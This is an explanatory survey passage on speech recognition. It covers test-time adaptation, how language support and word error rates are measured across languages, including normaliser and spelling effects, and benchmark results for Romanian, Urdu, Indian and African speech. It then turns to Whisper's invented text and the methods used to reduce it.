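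Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, with no training set at all. Many earlier methods push the model towards the answers it is already confident about, which backfires when it is confidently wrong. Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, show one such method making Whisper tiny worse on the 100 noisy recordings where its confidence was highest. Their alternative brings in an outside judge:

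1. Whisper transcribes the recording as usual.
2. The program inserts a short set of adjustable numbers, 1,536 in all, ahead of the decoder's input. Whisper then produces four more transcripts, with some randomness in its choice of words.
3. CLAP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches a sound, gives each transcript a score *r*.
4. The program adjusts Whisper and the inserted numbers so that transcripts with above-average scores become more likely.
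5. Whisper transcribes the recording again, and the program restores the original model before the next one.

The adjustment in the fourth step minimises this loss, where *ŷ_i* is one of the transcripts, *x* is the audio and *r̄* is the average score:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\,\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x)$$

A transcript that scores above average gets a positive weight, so lowering the loss raises its probability, while a transcript that scores below average becomes less likely. The method is limited by the accuracy of CLAP's scores, since a fluent but wrong transcript might match the sound well enough to score highly.

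Fang and colleagues report higher accuracy and less delay than earlier test-time methods, both on audiobooks with noise at 10 dB and on the second-language speakers in L2-Arctic. They tested only Whisper tiny, which has the most room to improve. The program restores the model after every recording, so the changes cannot build up and harm performance on other speech. However, it also has to repeat the adaptation for each recording, so someone with a strong accent gets no benefit from sentences it has already processed.

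## Performance across languages outside the standard tests

Whisper has tokens for 99 languages, MMS covers 1,107, and Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600. These totals are hard to compare because developers count languages by different standards and mostly test their models on recordings of people reading aloud.

### What it means to support a language

The easiest standard for counting a language as supported is that users can select it. OpenAI took Whisper's 99 language tokens from the program that identified the language of its training audio, so a language's presence on the list doesn't mean Whisper can transcribe it. Stricter standards give much lower counts.

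| Standard | Languages Whisper meets it in |
|---|---|
| A token for the language | 99 |
| Transcribed speech in the training data | 75 |
| WER below 50% on FLEURS | at least 53 |
| WER below 20% on FLEURS | at least 33 |

The second figure comes from Radford and colleagues. Elsewhere they count 96 languages besides English, but that count probably includes some with only translation data. The last two rows are a count from their results for large-v2 on 82 FLEURS languages. The error rate was over 100% in at least 12 of them, including Bengali, Punjabi and Somali.

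A token does not even guarantee the right alphabet. Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, tested seven sizes of Whisper on ten languages from FLEURS, with the correct language token set each time. The measure was the script fidelity rate (SFR):

$$\mathrm{SFR} = \frac{\text{characters in the language's usual script}}{\text{all characters except spaces and punctuation}}$$

In 20 of the 70 combinations of model and language, the SFR was below 10%. Whisper large-v3 scored 0.8% on Malayalam. Large-v2 wrote Bengali in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, which makes the transcript useless to most Bengali readers even where the sounds are right. Its WER of 113% shows that the output is bad but not why. Rahman chose six of the ten languages expecting trouble in them, so the failure rate across all of Whisper's languages is probably lower. MMS and SeamlessM4T version 2 never failed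 in this way. Google's small Gemma 4 model did on Urdu, but naming the script in the prompt raised its SFR from 6.5% to 97%.

### What the standard recordings leave out

FLEURS is useful for comparing languages because it has the same sentences in all of them. But speakers read the sentences aloud, so nobody hesitates, interrupts or switches to English halfway through, and the vocabulary comes from Wikipedia. The dataset also has few speakers. *RO-N3WS* (Diaconu, Vînaga and Alexe, 2026) reports that the Romanian part has 12 hours of speech from 19 people.

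The New Testament recordings behind MMS and much of Omnilingual ASR are even narrower, because most languages have a single narrator and the text is all scripture. For many small languages these two sources are the only test material, so a score on them is better than no score.

### Vowel signs and number formats

Outside English, the text normaliser can distort scores more than the choice of recordings. Whisper's normaliser for languages other than English replaces every character that Unicode classes as a "mark" with a space, including the vowel signs of Indian scripts. The Hindi words है (*hai*, "is") and हो (*ho*, "be") differ only in their vowel sign, so both become ह, and mistaking one for the other does not count as an error.

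The Hindi sentence यह एक उदाहरण है ("this is an example") has four words. If a recogniser gets only the last word wrong, writing हो instead of है, its WER is 25%. The normaliser deletes vowel signs, which reduces both है and हो to ह and splits उदाहरण into two words. The sentence then has five words, all counted as correct, and the WER is 0%.

Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, measured the effect with Whisper small on FLEURS.

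| Language | WER on raw text | WER after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.9% | 65.0% |
| Tamil | 93.3% | 51.8% |
| Malayalam | 287.4% | 135.2% |

The same normalisation step lowered the error by only 5.1 points in English and 3.2 in Finnish. Finnish keeps its accents because the program first merges each one with its letter. Some of the improvement in Indian languages is legitimate, since the normaliser also removes punctuation, but most of it probably is not. OpenAI used this normaliser for Whisper's own FLEURS scores, so the counts in the first table may overstate how well Whisper handles Indian languages. Manohar and colleagues report that Meta adopted the normaliser for MMS and SeamlessM4T.

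*The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) reports that many researchers still use OpenAI's normaliser, including NVIDIA in its multilingual tests and the organisers of the Open ASR Leaderboard. The leaderboard's other languages are all European, so vowel signs are not a problem there, but number formats are, because only the English version of the normaliser converts numbers. In a Romanian example from Diaconu and colleagues, the commercial recogniser Vatis transcribed a sentence about the minimum wage correctly, but wrote "1.863" where the reference transcript spelled the number out. Because of such differences, its WER was 38.7%.

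### Accepting more than one spelling

Correct words count as errors when their spelling differs from the reference transcript. Urdu writers spell *hoga* ("will be") as one word or two. *WER We Stand* (Arif, Farid and colleagues, 2024) found that every recogniser tested wrote two words where the reference had one. *Chahiye* ("should" or "is needed") has three common spellings, and Whisper large-v3 spelled it differently from the reference 3,173 times.

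Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, measured how much two valid transcripts can differ. They asked experienced transcribers to correct a recogniser's output in 22 Indian languages, leaving any acceptable spelling alone, and compared the corrected transcripts with the original human ones. On average, the two versions differed by 20.4% of words because of spelling, occasional human mistakes and unclear audio.

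Their remedy is to replace the single reference with a lattice, which lists the acceptable forms at each point in the sentence. An English lattice might accept "catalogue" or "catalog", "passbook" or "pass book", and "five six eight four nine" or "56849". A language model proposes the variants and native speakers correct the list. The orthographically informed word error rate (OIWER) is the lowest WER that a transcript *P* gets against any path *r* through the lattice *L*:

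$$\mathrm{OIWER}(P) = \min_{r \in L} \mathrm{WER}(P, r)$$

Scoring with OIWER instead of ordinary WER lowered the error of a version of NVIDIA's Canary fine-tuned on Indian languages by 6.3 points on average. It also changed the gaps between models. In Tamil, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed Canary by 17.4 points on WER but only 4.3 on OIWER, so most of the WER gap came from spelling differences.

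### Romanian and Urdu

Diaconu and colleagues collected 105 hours of Romanian television news from two channels and 21 hours of other speech. The first two rows of this table show Whisper large's results before and after fine-tuning on the news.

| Model | News (ProTV) | News (Antena 1) | Podcasts | Children's stories | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 12.3% | 5.9% | 11.7% | 10.9% | 27.3% |
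| Whisper large, fine-tuned | 2.9% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 14.0% | 31.7% |
| Whisper small | 31.6% | 26.8% | 31.9% | 41.1% | 60.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Romanian | 27.7% | 25.6% | 36.3% | 54.1% | 75.4% |
| Microsoft Transcribe | 2.9% | 4.8% | 11.5% | 17.6% | 31.1% |

In Romanian, Microsoft's system is excellent on news but makes roughly six to eleven times as many errors on films. Whisper large's accuracy varies less, and it does better than Microsoft's system on films and stories. Fine-tuning Whisper large on news made it worse on both, the kind of damage OpenAI warned of. Whisper small, which was much weaker in Romanian to begin with, improved on every kind of speech after the same fine-tuning.

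Whisper large does about as well on the Romanian podcasts as on read Romanian, where large-v2 had a word error rate of 14.4% on FLEURS. The podcast result overstates how well Whisper handles podcasts, because Diaconu and colleagues used its own output as the first draft of the reference transcripts. They also removed clips with music, overlapping speech or hesitations, which are common in real podcasts, and clips for which Whisper had invented text.

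In Urdu, Arif and colleagues compared two collections of read speech with 1.3 hours of conversation, which they recorded over internet calls.

| Model | Read speech (ARL) | Read speech (CSaLT) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 37.0% | 33.4% | 40.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 26.3% | 24.4% | 18.3% |
| MMS (1B) | 39.7% | 34.6% | 46.4% |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 30.1% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
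| SeamlessM4T large, version 2 | 24.0% | 20.6% | 30.0% |

SeamlessM4T large is best on read speech and Whisper large-v3 is best on conversation, so a developer who chose by the read scores would have picked the wrong model for calls. Whisper's surprisingly lower error on conversation may be partly because the ARL speakers also read out lists of people and places, and because many of the errors on read speech were only spelling differences. The conversations also came from just ten people, all computer science students. For an even smaller test, reported in *Assessing the Feasibility of Lightweight Whisper Models for Low-Resource Urdu Transcription*, Antall and Akhtar (2025) recorded about ten minutes of sentences read in quiet rooms. Whisper small had an error rate of 33.7% on these sentences and 55.7% on the conversations.

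### Telephone calls in India

The best large test of everyday speech is *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, home of the AI4Bharat research group, and the media company Josh Talks. It contains 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages from 36,691 speakers, with each region's share matched to its population. Many contributors used cheap smartphones on poor connections. Most of the recordings are private, so developers cannot train on them. The table gives spelling-tolerant error rates (OIWER) for five of the 14 systems tested.

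| System | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Malayalam | Odia | Bhojpuri | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 6.1% | 14.2% | 18.9% | 14.0% | 20.9% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 8.5% | 15.7% | 21.7% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 25.6% |
| IndicConformer | 8.2% | 10.7% | 19.9% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 35.4% | 24.7% |
| Omnilingual ASR (7B) | 13.7% | 22.8% | 43.1% | 52.0% | 72.6% | 31.4% | 48.2% |
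| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 44.9% | 64.2% | 97.0% | 72.5% | 49.0% | 60.4% |

Sarvam Audio, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, had the lowest or joint lowest error in 12 of the 15 languages. Bhogale and colleagues treat an error rate of 20% as a rough limit for practical use, and no system stayed below it in every language. Omnilingual ASR officially supports all 15 languages but stayed below 20% only in Hindi and Urdu. GPT-4o Transcribe, which predates OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe, did not stay below 20% in any language. Models that scored well on FLEURS often did much worse on the calls.

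Two features of the method may favour particular systems. Gemini 3 Flash generated the lists of acceptable spellings, which could help Google's models. IndicConformer, AI4Bharat's open model, produced the first drafts of the reference transcripts in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. It ranks first or second in those four languages and no higher than fourth in any other. This pattern does not prove bias, because human annotators checked the transcripts repeatedly and fewer systems support some of these languages.

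A second Indian test separates controlled recordings from difficult ones. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, tested ten systems on about 100 hours of speech in 22 languages. Recruited speakers supplied 43 hours, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 38.7 dB, and 56 hours came from internet videos, with an average of 10.8 dB. Some authors work at Sarvam AI, whose systems were among those tested. IndicConformer and Sarvam's Saaras had average error rates of roughly 10% to 15% on the recruited speakers and 27% to 34% on the videos. The error rate rose from 12.2% to 36.8% for Amazon's Transcribe and from 35.8% to 89.0% for GPT-4o Transcribe.

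These drops overstate the difference between studio recordings and everyday speech. The team deliberately kept video clips on which three recognisers disagreed or which contained sounds such as laughter and screaming. On recordings of the recruited speakers, Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 22% for read speech and nearly 39% for conversation. The conversations were less formal, but they also had poorer sound because they went through an 8 kHz telephone channel.

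### Spontaneous speech in African languages

*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested recognisers on WAXAL, a collection of people describing pictures in their own words in 19 African languages. It also tested the same models on FLEURS for the six languages in both collections. Each cell gives the WER on read speech (FLEURS), then on spontaneous speech (WAXAL).

| Language | Whisper large-v3 | MMS (1B) | Omnilingual ASR (7B) |
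|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 164% / 117% | 28% / 51% | 16% / 34% |
| Lingala | 73% / 78% | 15% / 30% | 12% / 35% |
| Shona | 115% / 111% | 24% / 33% | 15% / 25% |
| Fula | – | 48% / 56% | 44% / 53% |
| Luganda | – | 41% / 32% | 42% / 32% |
| Oromo | – | 66% / 32% | 60% / 45% |

In Amharic and Lingala, MMS and Omnilingual ASR make about two to three times as many errors on spontaneous speech as on read sentences from FLEURS. Training on FLEURS or similar recordings may account for part of that gap. In Luganda and Oromo, both models make more errors on the read sentences. The Oromo sample from FLEURS has only 41 recordings, but the Luganda sample has 300, so read speech is not always easier.

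Whisper has language tokens for only four of the 19 languages. It fails on spontaneous speech in all four, and on read speech in the three that FLEURS covers. SeamlessM4T version 2 supports five of the languages but is usable in at most one, Luganda, where its error rate is 27.7%. Its error rates in the other four are between 86% and 114%. Omnilingual ASR had the lowest average error rate, 52.3%, among the models that covered all 19 languages without further training.

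### Mixed languages and dialects

Many speakers of Urdu, Hindi or Yoruba switch to English for a word or a clause. *UrduSpeech* (ul Haq, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Urdu clips with and without such switches, taken from sources such as interviews, dramas and vlogs. Whisper large-v3's error rate rose from 28.9% on clips without switches to 53.2% on clips with them, and that of a 1-billion-parameter Omnilingual model rose from 29.5% to 49.9%. Whisper often wrote the English words in Urdu script or translated them. The reference transcripts kept English in Latin letters, so some of these errors are differences in script that an Urdu reader could accept. Translation is a worse error because the transcript no longer shows the words the speaker used.

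Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.3% without English and 2.8% with it. Those figures deserve little weight, because the annotators made the reference transcripts by correcting Gemini's output. In *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), who work at the data company Perle AI, tested five commercial services on English mixed with German, Persian and two varieties of Arabic. The best, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, had an overall word error rate (WER) of 13.2%, which is a more plausible figure for a good commercial system.

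Dialects make it hard to decide what counts as one language. India's 2011 census lists Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi under Hindi, and where a recogniser has no setting for them, *Voice of India* either prompted it or used its Hindi setting. Sarvam Audio makes four times as many errors in Bhojpuri as in Hindi, so a score for standard Hindi is little guide to accuracy for these speakers. Across the four systems that handle all 15 languages, average error rates by district ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the north, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in the south. Error rates were 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region.

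Error can vary as much within one language as between languages. In *Vimarsha*, IndicConformer's error was 18.2% for the district of Hassan in southern Karnataka and 54.9% for Koppal in the north of the state. The researchers suggest that contact with Urdu and Marathi has changed northern Kannada. Such dialects often have no settled spelling. A lattice can remove some of the unfair penalties this causes, but only if annotators know the local forms.

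### Women and men

Every system in the *Voice of India* study recognised women's speech slightly better than men's, by 3.1% to 4.3%. In Shah and colleagues' robustness tests, recognisers did worse for women on Spanish audiobooks. The direction of the gap can therefore change with the language, though these tests also differ in models and recording conditions. In *Vimarsha*, IndicConformer's error rates for women and men differed by less than 2 points. Both Indian teams average the gap over all their languages, which could hide larger gaps in opposite directions, so a developer needs separate figures for each language.

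### Partial accuracy and local data

Developers can reply that an imperfect transcript is still useful. In some languages, word error rate (WER) makes transcripts seem harder to read than they are. The best fine-tuned model in Olufemi and colleagues' study had an average WER of 31.5% but a character error rate of only 9.8%. Many of the smaller models' errors were like writing the Acholi word *kacato* as "ka cato", which a speaker can easily decode. The Romanian, Urdu and Indian teams that built these tests also used imperfect transcripts, having people correct a model's drafts instead of transcribing everything from scratch. That works when someone checks the text. Olufemi and colleagues consider the error rates too high for uses such as healthcare without further validation.

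Local speakers can improve a model with their own recordings. Fine-tuning on 25 to 200 hours of speech per language brought a 300-million-parameter MMS model to an average error rate of 36.2% on the African test, well below the 52.3% of the 7-billion-parameter Omnilingual model without fine-tuning. In Luganda, 37 hours reduced the error rate to 16.7%. The small model also runs about four times faster than real time on a single processor thread, so it does not need expensive hardware.

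Fine-tuning on only three hours of real Romanian news speech cut Whisper small's error rate on ProTV from 31.6% to 16.6%, while the same amount of synthetic speech cut it only to 24.3%. Three hours of news made little difference to its error rate on films.

Training on local data has limits, however. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* found that recognition of some languages improved little after 100 hours of training data. In Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, every fine-tuned model in the WAXAL test still got at least 69% of words wrong after training on 82 hours. Failure to distinguish similar vowels accounts for 10 to 13 percentage points of that error rate, and the rest is unexplained.

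A community cannot rely on data from neighbouring languages. Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned an Omnilingual model on 18 of 19 languages and tested it on the one left out. They repeated this for seven languages, and each time the model did 6 to 47 points worse than before fine-tuning. Giving the 7-billion-parameter model ten transcribed examples worked better, but it still did 19 points worse than a small model trained on the language itself. Training one model on all 19 languages together avoided the problem, though that model did about one point worse than separate models.

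## Invented text and other failures of generated transcripts

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studies hallucinations, whole sentences in a transcript that nobody spoke. These are more serious than a mistranscribed word. A reader who sees "orchestra violence", an example from the paper, can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins". But a hallucination can read as smoothly as the correct text around it, so the reader may have no reason to doubt it.

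### Why a decoder invents, repeats and skips

An autoregressive decoder such as Whisper's chooses each token from the audio *X* and the text so far. Clear speech mostly settles the choice. Silence, music and mumbling carry little information about words, so the probabilities drift towards those of a plain language model continuing a text:

$$p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, X) \approx p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

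Such a model writes fluent text whether or not anyone is talking. When there is no speech, Whisper can end the transcript immediately or output its "no speech" marker, but Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that it is worst at stopping.

The out-of-sync and partial captions in Whisper's web data add to the problem, because partial captions train a decoder to leave words out. "Thanks for watching" is one of Whisper's most common invented phrases, probably because some captions thank viewers over closing music.

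Loops arise because the model chooses what to write next based on the text it has already written, so each repeated phrase makes another repeat more likely. Zolkepli tested this with 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase recurs a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, Whisper large-v3-turbo wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the clip contained. Large-v3, which has a much larger decoder, had no such problem at the same percentile.

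A CTC recogniser does not predict each word from the text it has already produced, so unclear audio tends to result in misspelt fragments instead of fluent prose. It can also label silence as blank, but it can still produce text when nobody speaks. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested two recognisers on 8,732 short clips of city sounds. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of them and a CTC model for 13.52%.

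CTC models and transducers both depend on the encoder to keep the transcript tied to the sound. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed parts of the encoder in one model of each kind. Bypassing the final block made the output diverge on nearly every recording, while bypassing middle blocks had little effect. The paper presents this as a precondition for hallucination, not a full explanation of it.

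### What average error hides

Suppose a recogniser adds one invented ten-word sentence to the transcript of a 10,000-word recording. The word error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. Developers would treat a change that small as noise, even if the sentence accused somebody of a crime.

A single wrong word can change the meaning of a transcript. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, give the example of "take the medication" transcribed as "skip the medication". A transcript can also keep much the same meaning despite a high word error rate (WER). "They came over to eat with us" has a WER of 120% against the reference "They joined us for dinner".

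In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) counted hallucinations separately from other errors. They ran 1,000 recordings from each of several collections through 20 recognisers and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare every transcript with the correct one. The hallucination rate is the share of recordings whose transcript contains invented text.

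| Recogniser | Medical dialogues: WER | Medical dialogues: hallucination rate | US Supreme Court: WER | US Supreme Court: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.2% | 4.5% | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (multilingual, fine-tuned on English) | 47.9% | 13.7% | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| SeamlessM4T large | 44.5% | 27.4% | 34.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 25.5% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 37.1% |

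Whisper's error rates on the two collections are almost equal, but it hallucinated more than three times as often on the court recordings. The wav2vec 2.0 model, which has no autoregressive decoder, produced few hallucinations relative to its number of errors. On the medical dialogues it still hallucinated more often than Whisper, because it made many more errors overall.

These rates are approximate because GPT-4o mini judged the transcripts without access to the audio and may have counted badly garbled words as invented. It agreed with a human judge 60% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time. Still, the hallucination rate was clearly higher for collections that resembled LibriSpeech less in the models' internal features (correlation 0.91).

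### Careless Whisper

Koenecke and colleagues used nearly 40 hours of English interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection in which people with aphasia and a control group talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. The researchers cut recordings of 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each. They sent the segments to OpenAI's paid Whisper service in April and May 2023, with default settings and the language set to English.

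"Careless Whisper" looked for hallucinations by transcribing each audio segment twice, because invented text often changes from one run to the next. The study flagged segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper had written more than the person said, then checked them by hand. In one segment, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added a line about egg wash.

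They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because this method misses any invented text that was identical in both runs.

The 187 segments gave 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. In one, a story about a boy and an umbrella gained a "terror knife" and several killings.
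- 13% contained invented names, relationships or illnesses.
- 8% imitated an authority such as a broadcaster, thanked viewers or gave a web address.

Some transcripts fall into more than one group. The definition of harm is broad enough to include a stray "Thank you for watching!", but the violent and false personal statements alone make up a substantial share.

Hallucinations affected 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% from the control group. When the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other characteristics, the gap widened slightly, to 1.8% against 1.1%. They suspect pauses, which took up 41% of the aphasia recordings and 15% of the others. In a regression, longer pauses predicted hallucination, and aphasia itself was no longer significant at the 5% level. But within each group, segments with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than the rest,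 so pauses are unlikely to be the whole cause.

None of the services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced a comparable hallucination on the 187 segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, the comparison favours the rivals because the researchers chose those segments because Whisper had hallucinated on them. The set would exclude a segment where only Google's recogniser invented text.

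In December 2023 the researchers sent the 187 segments to Whisper again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. Chance cannot explain this drop, because the spring runs had produced hallucinations in an average of about 83% of these segments. The researchers also tested a random sample of 250 segments from the full set and found one new case. They attribute the drop to an update that OpenAI made in late November. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, calls for community-driven audits that can keep up with such changes.

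Later evidence shows that other companies' recognisers hallucinate too. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and marked any transcribed text that had no counterpart in the audio. Whisper large-v3 invented text in 23.8% of the clips, NVIDIA's Canary in 33.6% and its Parakeet, a transducer, in 33.7%. The team chose clips on which seven recognisers disagreed most, so the rates do not represent ordinary use. Many of the inventions were short fillers such as "okay", but GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of each model's inventions as severe distortions of meaning. Some occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%.

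### Silence, music and street noise

The simplest test for invented text is to transcribe audio without speech, because the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test. The table compares its result for Whisper large-v3 with two others.

| Test | Audio | What counts as a failure | Failures |
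|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 clips of sounds, noise and silence | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,732 clips of city sounds | Any output | 99.97% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |
| Zolkepli | 600 clips of music | Words | 97.0% |

The spread is partly due to differences in settings and in the definition of failure, which can include errors that do little harm, such as a stray full stop. Zolkepli switched off some of Whisper's usual safeguards and had it detect the language, whereas Barański and colleagues set the language to English.

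The same phrases recur in the invented text. In the largest test, "thank you" made up a quarter of the inventions and "thanks for watching" another tenth. The length of the audio also affects how often Whisper invents text. When the researchers cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

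Non-speech audio can also make Whisper hallucinate on a recording it otherwise transcribes perfectly. Barański and colleagues added sounds before or after the speech in 80 such recordings. One second of added sound caused detectable hallucinations in 0.3% of cases, and thirty seconds caused them in 44.5%.

Standard test sets rarely contain stretches without speech. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for long loops of repeated text and for words transcribed where a voice detector found no speech. These errors appeared in 54.7% of AudioSet's YouTube clips, but in only 0.41% of GigaSpeech's clips and 0.05% of VoxPopuli's parliamentary speeches. GigaSpeech also draws on YouTube, but its makers had cut the clips to fit the speech. A recogniser can therefore do very well on a leaderboard and still invent text during a pause in a phone call.

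### Retraining the decoder to stay quiet

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of Whisper's decoder that cause hallucinations. Each of its 32 layers has 20 attention heads, units that determine which earlier positions the layer draws on. The team disabled one head number at a time across all the layers and repeated the city-sound test. Disabling numbers 1, 6 and 11 together, which removed 96 of the 640 heads, cut the hallucination rate from 99.97% to 24.1%. These heads also contribute to accurate transcription, since the error on LibriSpeech test-clean rose from 2.12% to 3.57% without them.

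Next the team kept every head but retrained those three heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. After five passes, the hallucination rate was 15.5% and the test-clean error was 2.19%. Retraining the entire decoder in this way cut hallucinations to 0.01% but raised the test-clean error to 100%.

Training on non-speech audio can also make a model miss some real speech, a milder form of damage that is easy to overlook. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper turbo whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for Whisper large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of short phrases spoken by synthetic voices, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of the clips of repeated speech. Specialising in Malay may account for some of the loss.

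To fix this, Zolkepli trained models on both cases. He collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent, in 100 languages, and generated recordings of synthetic voices speaking them. He then fine-tuned 33 pairs of models, with the two in each pair differing only in whether they were trained on these recordings. Adding the recordings reduced invented words on real voice-free audio in 31 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. It still wrote words on 47.8% of the real voice-free recordings, down from 99.9%.

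*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that hallucinations can be predicted from the encoder's features, most easily in its deeper layers. Adjusting those features cut Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

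### Safeguards for long recordings

To stop errors in one of Whisper's 30-second windows from upsetting the next, Radford and colleagues added five safeguards:

1. **Beam search.** The program keeps the five most probable partial transcripts instead of committing to the likeliest token each time. The aim is to prevent loops.
2. **Temperature fallback.** Temperature controls how randomly the program picks tokens. It starts at 0, which always gives the likeliest one, and rises in steps of 0.2 up to 1.0 if the transcript looks bad. One warning sign is an average log probability below −1. The other is text that shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4 under gzip, a file-compression program, because repetitive text compresses well.
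3. **Silence detection.** The program treats a window as silent if the "no speech" marker has a probability above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1. The marker alone proved unreliable.
4. **Earlier text.** The decoder receives the previous window's transcript as context, provided the temperature is below 0.5.
5. **A limit on the first timestamp.** It must fall within the first second, which stops the model from skipping the opening words.

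The average log probability over the *n* tokens of a transcript is:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, X)$$

A log probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. A short stock phrase to which the model assigns a high probability can pass both this check and the compression check. A high log probability also overrides the silence detector.

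The table shows WERs as Radford and colleagues added each safeguard to those before it. The average covers seven collections.

| Safeguard added | Average | TED talks | *The Late Show* | CORAAL interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 3.95% | 5.16% | 22.0% |
| Beam search | 10.6% | 4.16% | 5.71% | 20.0% |
| Temperature fallback | 10.6% | 4.16% | 5.71% | 20.0% |
| Silence detection | 10.2% | 3.56% | 4.61% | 19.4% |
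| Earlier text | 10.0% | 3.42% | 6.16% | 18.1% |
| First-timestamp limit | 10.0% | 3.51% | 5.26% | 19.1% |

With all the steps applied, the error was lower on six collections and slightly higher on *The Late Show*. Several steps helped with some recordings and hurt with others. For example, giving the model the earlier text cut the error on CORAAL but raised it by a third on *The Late Show*, perhaps because a mistake in one window caused more in the next. Temperature fallback had no effect when added to beam search.

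Beam search may also encourage stock phrases. When Barański and colleagues raised the number of candidates from one to five on speech with added sounds, the share of recordings with detected hallucinations rose from 19.5% to 28.2%. Their breakdown implies that loops stayed at about 15% of recordings while stock phrases rose from about 5% to 15%.

Many users do not have these safeguards. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program that companies use to run models, has no settings for the silence, compression or log-probability thresholds, or for the use of earlier text.

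Using a separate voice detector to remove non-speech before Whisper receives the audio can prevent more hallucinations. In Barański and colleagues' test, the Silero detector cut hallucinations from 21.3% to 0.2% and the WER from 104.8% to 8.0%. Deleting loops and known stock phrases as well lowered the WER to 6.5%. But Wang and colleagues note that Silero classifies only 61% of clips correctly in another collection of noises, so it would let many sounds through.

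### Recognisers built on large language models

Many newer recognisers attach a speech encoder to a large language model, which is even better at predicting what text should come next. Whether they hallucinate less than Whisper depends on the model. OpenAI reports that the December 2025 version of GPT-4o mini Transcribe produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than "Whisper v2" and about 70% fewer than earlier GPT-4o transcription models in an internal test with background noise and silence. These figures imply that the earlier GPT-4o models produced about two thirds fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2.

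Qwen2-Audio, from Alibaba, hallucinated five times as often as Whisper large-v3 on Atwany and colleagues' medical dialogues. Xu and colleagues tested other models on noise recordings that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of them, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%. Xu and colleagues' own model, trained to detect unreliable sound, did so for 4.5%. No single test covers all these systems and Whisper, but the range of results suggests that training matters more than the presence of a language model.

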